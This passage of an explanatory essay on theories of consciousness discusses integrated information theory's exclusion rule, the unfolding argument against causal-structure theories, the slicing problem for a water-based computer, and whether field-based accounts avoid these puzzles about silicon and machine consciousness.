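This makes invariance true but much less useful. People want to know whether a silicon copy of a particular brain would be conscious, and they can't compare two universes to find out. In practice, most surroundings probably make no difference. A chair has some effect on the brain of the person sitting in it, but the brain's own parts affect one another far more, so the chair and the brain together are unlikely to score higher than the brain alone.

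Engineers who built a silicon brain would need to be more careful about what they connected it to. Suppose they mounted it on a board with a second set of chips that constantly checked and corrected its signals. The corrections might never change what the silicon brain did. But if the two sets of chips were so densely connected that together they scored higher than the silicon brain alone, the silicon brain would stop being a conscious system in its own right. The same silicon brain on a simpler board could be conscious.

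The boundary also moves because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, φs depends on a system's current state, so the patches of matter that win the comparison change from moment to moment. Under IIT, every piece of matter belongs to exactly one winning patch at any time, and most of these patches have almost no experience. A copy might match a brain's conscious region at one moment, but a second later that region might include different neurons. A defender of invariance therefore can't choose one part of the brain in advance and require only that part to match.

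Theories without an exclusion rule allow more conclusions from a local graph. If having a workspace is sufficient for consciousness, a system with a workspace is conscious whatever surrounds it, but this brings back the problem of overlapping subjects.

### The unfolding argument

In IIT, consciousness depends on a system's causal structure, meaning how its parts affect one another. Two systems can do the same thing with different causal structures. Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that no theory of this kind can be tested. Their unfolding argument also targets recurrent processing theory.

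A lamp with a button shows what unfolding is. Each press switches the lamp between on and off. In one design, a single unit affects itself, so it keeps its state until somebody presses the button. A second design has no loops. A chain of units passes along a record of the presses, one place every second, and a final unit lights the lamp when the record contains an odd number of presses. With 3,600 units in the chain, the two lamps behave the same way for an hour, apart from a possible slight delay. After that, the earliest presses drop off the end of the chain.

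Mathematically, anyone can unfold a network with loops in this way, as long as they only want to match its behaviour for a limited time. The result is a feedforward network, in which signals never return to where they have been. For a brain, it would be unimaginably large. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report and do.
2. For any network with loops, some feedforward network would produce the same reports and behaviour.
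3. So no test of this kind could show that the first network is conscious and the second isn't.
4. A theory that says only the first is conscious therefore goes beyond any possible evidence, and a theory that says both are conscious has given up the claim that loops matter.

According to IIT, only the network with feedback is conscious, because a feedforward network has a φs of zero. Simple cases of unfolding need only existing technology. Researchers have described pairs of table-top electronic circuits that do the same job, one with feedback and one without.

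Kleiner (2024), in *Topics in Mathematical Consciousness Science*, gives a more general version. Researchers test a theory by comparing a prediction with an inference. The prediction is the experience that the theory assigns to a system based on its inner workings, and the inference is the experience that researchers attribute to it based on reports or behaviour. If the two are independent, someone could replace the system with another that behaves identically but works differently inside. The inference would stay the same. If the prediction changes, it can't match the inference in both cases, so at least one of the systems counts as evidence against the theory. Kleiner proves that, given independence, such a mismatch is possible for any theory that is even minimally informative.

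Making the prediction and the inference completely dependent on each other would be no better. If a theory said that an experience is whatever a system reports, the two could never differ, and no result could count against the theory. So the argument gives little support to the idea that only behaviour matters.

In *Causal Composition* (2019), Albantakis and Tononi reply that equivalent behaviour was never supposed to guarantee equivalent experience. The small systems in the previous section illustrate this, since they respond identically but have different values of Φ. *What we are is more than what we do* says more generally that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing".

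This explains why IIT treats the two lamps differently, but not how anyone could find out that IIT is right. A better answer to that problem is that scientists don't have to trust every report, and they have good reason to trust those of ordinary people who are awake and have no unusual brain damage. So, as with counting subjects, they can test IIT's predictions about when such people lose consciousness. If those predictions are more accurate than its rivals', we have some reason to believe its claims about other systems. An unfolded brain would produce the same words as a person, but they wouldn't be the same kind of evidence, because nobody has established that such systems report their experiences accurately.

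A weakness of this answer is that all the evidence would come from human brains, which have loops, so it would never directly test the claim that loops are necessary. Scientists often apply a theory to cases they haven't tested, but they usually expect to be able to test those cases eventually.

The argument doesn't refute causal-graph invariance, because the two lamps have different graphs. Chalmers claims only that the same organisation is sufficient for the same experience, so he can leave open whether an unfolded brain would be conscious. IIT can't leave this open, because its criterion is also supposed to be necessary.

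### Slicing a computer made of water

The unfolding argument is about two systems that behave alike but have different causal graphs, whereas the two systems in Chris Percy and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson's slicing problem have the same graph.

They imagine a computer with pipes in place of wires, in which a stream of water stands for 1 and no stream for 0. One gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Its two input pipes point at each other, so if both streams flow, they collide and fall into a cup that leads to the output pipe. If only one flows, it shoots past the cup and drains away. Swapping the output pipe with the drain gives a gate that outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1. Engineers can build every other logical operation from these two gates and a stream that is always on, so with enough pipes the machine could run any program.

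Each gate has the same design at every depth, so a thin sheet can slide down the middle of every pipe and gate at once and divide each stream lengthwise. This makes two computers, each running the same program as before. Food colouring added to one half never reaches the other. Pulling the sheet out turns the two back into one.

If the program was enough for consciousness, the sheet seems to create a second conscious system without adding any water. Ten rounds of halving would produce 1,024 computers, each with about a thousandth of the water. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson consider two answers for someone who thinks consciousness is a matter of computation.

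One option is to count each run of the program as a separate subject. The number of subjects then doubles when the sheet goes in and halves when it comes out. This isn't contradictory, since a thick rope can also be divided into two thin ropes without adding any fibres. But it has uncomfortable moral consequences. If the computer were in pain, inserting a thin sheet of plastic would double the number of sufferers, and removing it might count as ending a life.

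The other answer is to count kinds of computation, so two identical runs count as one subject. This becomes a problem when one half changes slightly. If the smallest difference creates a second subject, a tiny disturbance multiplies subjects, just as the sheet did. If the difference must first pass some threshold, the number of subjects still jumps at that point. If the second subject appears gradually, the number of subjects isn't a whole number for a while. This last result is a weaker objection than it looks, because Schwitzgebel and Nelson would accept it.

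Counting kinds also has worse moral consequences. Suppose three people are in similar but not identical pain. On this view, if a doctor could make their brains run the same computation, there would be only one sufferer. It might then be right to make the mildest pain worse to match the other two, though it is hard to believe this would help anyone.

Causal-graph invariance implies that the halves' experiences are exactly alike, but it leaves open whether there is one experience or two.

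The slicing problem also assumes that the computer is a single system before the sheet is inserted. But the water at the front of each pipe already flows through the front of each gate, much as it does after the sheet is in place. Without an exclusion rule, the front half, the back half and the whole might all meet the criterion before slicing. Inserting the sheet would then reduce the number of qualifying systems from three to two. Removing it would join the two halves, with new links along the whole length of every pipe.

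Under IIT, the answer depends on how the pipes are arranged. If the machine is laid out like an ordinary computer, it presumably divides into small complexes with or without the sheet. If its gates form a well-connected grid, it could be one complex before the slice and two afterwards, each with the same Φ as the original. IIT's supporters would then have to accept that the total amount of experience had doubled.

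### Fields instead of graphs

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson suggest that the slicing problem arises from treating consciousness as computation, and that a theory based on physical fields could avoid it. A field, such as the electromagnetic field, has a value at every point in space. If the amount of experience depended on the energy in a field, slicing a conscious system would divide its experience between the halves without increasing the total. Energy alone can't be enough for experience, since a hospital scanner's magnet stores far more of it than a brain does. They therefore add that the field must have the right configuration, but nobody has worked out in detail which configurations qualify.

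Gómez-Emilsson also objects to using causal graphs to debate substrate independence. A graph represents the brain as a set of point-like events that influence one another. If experience belongs to a field that spreads across the brain, the graph leaves out the thing that is conscious. Anyone who argues that two systems with the same graph must have the same experience has already assumed that fields don't matter.

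Barrett and colleagues have a similar complaint about IIT, although they are more sympathetic to it. IIT's separate units fit badly with the continuous fields of physics, so they suggest rewriting the theory to apply to fields. They consider the electromagnetic field the best candidate because it can take on complex configurations. Neurons would still be essential because they shape the field. IIT's supporters, by contrast, have mostly worked with examples in which someone has already divided the world into units before the calculation begins. *Fixed Buckets Can’t (Phenomenally) Bind* mentions that they have found significant integrated information in many cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that each follow a fixed rule.

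A supporter of causal graphs can reply that a finer graph could include the fields. Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into a grid of small boxes and calculate how each box affects its neighbours. We could do the same for the electromagnetic field in a brain, because what happens at each point depends on its immediate surroundings. With small enough boxes and short enough time steps, the graph would match the field as closely as we liked.

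This answers the charge of begging the question, since the principle can now cover fields too, but it makes substrate independence harder to defend. Chips that copied every neuron's inputs and outputs would probably produce a different electromagnetic field, so the silicon brain would match the original on the graph of neurons but differ on the finer one. The reply also works only if a very close approximation is enough. If experience depended on a field being perfectly continuous, no finite graph would capture it. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that the quantities in IIT's own measure stay finite as the number of possible states increases, so the measure may not work for ever finer graphs.

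Those who think fields matter also face a difficulty. If the brain's field affects when neurons fire, a graph of neurons that shows only synapses is missing some arrows, and surgeons would need chips that produce the field and respond to it. Chalmers could accept this, because it only makes the chips harder to build. But if the field has no effect on firing, people would say the same things about their experience whatever happened to the field, so their reports could never be evidence that it matters. The unfolding argument raised the same problem for IIT.

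Kleiner describes another way a graph might leave something out. If consciousness affects how a brain's states change over time, an ordinary computer can't be conscious, because engineers design and test processors to prevent any departure from the prescribed computation. A simulation based on current neuroscience would then follow the graph perfectly but leave out that effect. It's an open question whether the effect exists, but Kleiner observes that most theories of consciousness take the neuroscientific account of the brain as fixed, which leaves no room for it.
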